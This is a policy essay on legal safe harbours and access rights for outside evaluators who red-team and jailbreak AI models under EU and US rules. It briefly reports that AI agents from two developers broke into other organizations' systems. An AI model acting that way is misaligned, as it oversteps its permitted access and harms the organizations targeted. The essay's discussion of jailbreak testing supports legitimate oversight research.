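The European Commission could not penalize developers of these models until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information or access to a model, order a company to withdraw one, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls informal talks with companies its "first tool of choice". Because the code is voluntary, a fine would have to be based on a breach of the Act itself. Suspending an evaluator might be evidence that a company wasn't managing its risks properly, but it wouldn't automatically be illegal.

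Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, a step that can precede a formal investigation. But most of those companies may have received only questions about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes separate safety questions to selected developers about what access they gave external evaluators and how they followed up on the evaluators' recommendations.

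Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests that companies run for research. This matters less for the promised access after release, because those models are already on the market.

As far as public reports show, the Commission has not penalized any company for refusing or punishing an evaluator. It has few people to pursue such cases. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

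### When the Commission does the testing

The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, it can demand any access that suits the evaluation, including access to the model's parameters, its source code and everything the company's own employees can use. The company must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. A ban on jailbreaking would be such a constraint if the company applied it to the Commission's testers.

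The Commission can even make a company switch off any logging that would track the tests. The company could not then flag the testers' prompts as an attack or learn which weaknesses they were looking for.

This is the strongest access any of these rules provide, but it belongs to the Commission, so an academic can't demand it for their own study. Appointed experts must also keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential, so the public may learn less from them than from a university's paper.

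The Commission's power covers only the model it is evaluating, so it does little for cross-model testing. If an expert evaluating Gemini wanted to use Claude to write the attacks, Anthropic's ban on circumventing other platforms' guardrails would still apply, unless Anthropic agreed or the Commission was evaluating Claude too. The code has a similar gap. It protects evaluators from retaliation for "their testing", but this probably doesn't include using one company's model to attack another's, because the purpose of the access is to learn about the risks of the company's own model. An evaluator approved by both companies could argue that it does.

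### What American law offers

In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". They could keep that promise by opening a bug bounty, contest or prize. They did not promise to change their usage terms, and the government had no penalty for companies that did too little. This helps explain how a company could sign the commitment and still ban jailbreaks.

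In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress for two changes. The first was to extend a safe harbour in a proposed law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to cover generative AI. The bill would protect research on social media, but they thought it probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API and Microsoft's cloud.

The second change concerned the Defense Department. Congress had already told the department to create a bug bounty for AI models it was adopting, but only for security flaws. Klyman and colleagues drafted a law that would extend the bounty to "unsafe model behaviors". The department would also have to ensure, where appropriate, that its supplier contracts allowed participation in the bounty.

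The contract requirement cleverly uses the government's buying power. A company that wanted the department's business would have to accept the tests, and OpenAI has already changed other terms for US government customers. But the requirement would help only bounty participants, and only when testing models the department was adopting.

Congress has not enacted either change, as far as public reports show. Newer federal measures focus on testing by the government or by auditors. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough for review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Developers then submit those models voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the government gets 30 days to examine a model before other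 trusted partners receive it. The review benchmarks are classified and measure models' ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks, so the order does little to help people who study bias or leaked secrets.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes two bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to Congress. An audit requirement guarantees that someone outside the company examines the model, but it doesn't protect people who test the model without being hired to, such as students.

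The main state laws also concern disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, and report critical incidents. It protects certain employees who raise concerns, but not outside testers. Members of the public can report critical incidents to the state, although a jailbreak that has harmed nobody would rarely count as one. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law limits what a company can put in its usage terms.

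Britain has no general AI statute, and its government institute tests models with the companies' cooperation. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect good-faith security researchers from punishment if they meet strict conditions. The change could help someone who gets an AI agent to reveal a password, but the provider could still close their account.

### The precedent in social media

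Stanford HAI argues that governments should require safe harbours if AI companies don't adopt them, and cites Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give outside researchers two kinds of access.

Researchers who study risks to the public can ask for publicly available data, such as posts. Vetted researchers can also get internal data. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to keep the data secure. A national regulator decides who qualifies. If sharing the data would endanger the platform's security or trade secrets, the platform then has 15 days to ask for changes and must suggest another way to meet the request.

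In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. The Commission treated a contract term as part of the violation because X's terms of service had barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. Testers would want a similar rule for AI to cover restrictive usage terms in the same way.

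The case against X took about two years to reach a fine. Claude Fable 5 had a successor within three months, so a tester who waited two years for a ruling would get access to a model few people still used. The process for requesting internal data opened only in late October 2025, more than a year and a half after the law fully took effect.

AI testing is also riskier for the company than platform research, because a tester who jailbreaks a model can create new dangerous instructions, while a researcher who collects posts about an election copies existing material. This is a reason for stricter vetting in some subjects. The platform rule is still a better model than the EU's AI code in one respect, because under it a regulator, rather than the company being studied, chooses the researchers.

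### Government testers or accredited ones?

Government testers don't depend on a company for income, can handle classified information, and in the EU can compel access. But politicians set their budgets and priorities. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) questioned whether CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, had the money and authority it needed. The article quoted a critic who feared that evaluations would become "another political tool".

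Private evaluators can cover more subjects and may be freer to publish, but the company under test often picks and pays them. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, which had earlier published Klyman and colleagues' proposals, published a plan for a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, provide funding and assign auditors to audits. Assigning auditors would matter most, because an evaluator who expected the next job from the clearinghouse would have less reason to please the company.

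No single standard yet defines who counts as independent. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organization leaders proposed conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under their proposal, evaluators should have full editorial control, and no company should own them, make their pay depend on what they find, or have other significant business with them.

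A firm that Google paid to test Gemini last spring might now want to test Claude. Under the EU code, the firm would be independent of Anthropic, because the code covers only ties to the company being tested. The Commission would have to consider the Google contract before appointing the firm, because the regulation covers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Under the open letter, the contract might be acceptable if it was only for evaluation, but not if the firm also sold Google training data.

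The standards differ even more for a rival developer. OpenAI could qualify to test Claude under the code if Anthropic's criteria allowed it, but it could hardly serve as the Commission's expert, because that expert must be independent of every provider. Mutual tests like those in 2025 could therefore continue under the code, but they can't replace the Commission's own tests.

### Should access be compulsory?

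A good argument for requiring access by law is that several companies told Klyman and colleagues they would not change their policies until the government made them. A law would also remove companies' fear of being the first to change.

Providers can answer that access creates dangers. A version of a model without safeguards could help someone plan a biological attack, and each additional user has a password that a criminal could steal. Access to a model's written reasoning could also help people who want to train their own models to imitate it. And if law required free access for everyone who asked, a provider would have to pay for tests of any size or quality.

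Klyman and colleagues go too far when they reply that testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A hostile government may well find a universal jailbreak by itself, but if one leaked from a careless laboratory, an amateur who would never have found it could use it.

The objections are much stronger against a duty to open up the model than against a duty not to punish testers. If a student plays the code-word game through a paid account, the provider reveals no secrets and loses no money by leaving the account open. A law could forbid retaliation for such tests without requiring the provider to hand over anything new. It could also include the limits suggested for a shared exemption, such as emergency pauses and separate approval for weapons research.

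The law would also need an appeal much quicker than the two years that the case against X took.

### Which clauses would change?

The rules and proposals mostly concern access and jailbreaking. They do much less about competing products and the reuse of outputs.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it helps | Effect on bans on jailbreaking | Effect on competitive-use and output-reuse clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
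| EU code, safety chapter | Evaluators the company admits | The company promises not to punish a breach, under five conditions | Not mentioned; may protect training that a test requires |
| EU implementing regulation | The Commission and its experts | Overrides them for the evaluation | Overrides them only where they would impede the evaluation |
| Digital Services Act | Researchers studying large platforms | None for an ordinary AI service | None |
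| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public, through disclosure | None | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Government reviewers | Depends on what the developer agrees to | Depends on what the developer agrees to |
| Safe harbour proposed to Congress | Researchers on AI services | Intended to protect them; details depend on the wording | None unless Congress adds it |
| Defense Department bounty, as proposed | Participants in the bounty | Suppliers' contracts would have to allow participation | Not mentioned |

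Suppose Anthropic admits a student as an evaluator under the EU code, and the student trains a judge model on Claude's replies to score the test. The student can argue that training the judge was part of the testing, so Anthropic may not retaliate. The argument fails if the student later releases the judge as a safety filter, as it does under the 2024 safe-harbour wording. It would also fail for someone who joined as an evaluator and used the replies to train a chatbot, and Anthropic would have good reason to want that result.

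To protect the judge model, a legislature would have to address reuse explicitly. It could void contract terms to the extent that they stop researchers from training a model solely to test AI systems, or from sharing that model with others who want to check the results. EU law already voids some contractual bans on studying software. Providers could still ban training general-purpose models.

Competitive-use clauses need a narrower change. The law could provide that evaluating a model and publishing the results does not count as building a competing product, even when a rival does it. Google could then compare Claude with Gemini without Anthropic's consent, but training Gemini on Claude's replies would still breach the terms. Google could also lawfully use the published scores to decide what to fix in Gemini, and Anthropic would have to accept that, just as a carmaker has to accept that competitors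 read its crash-test reports.
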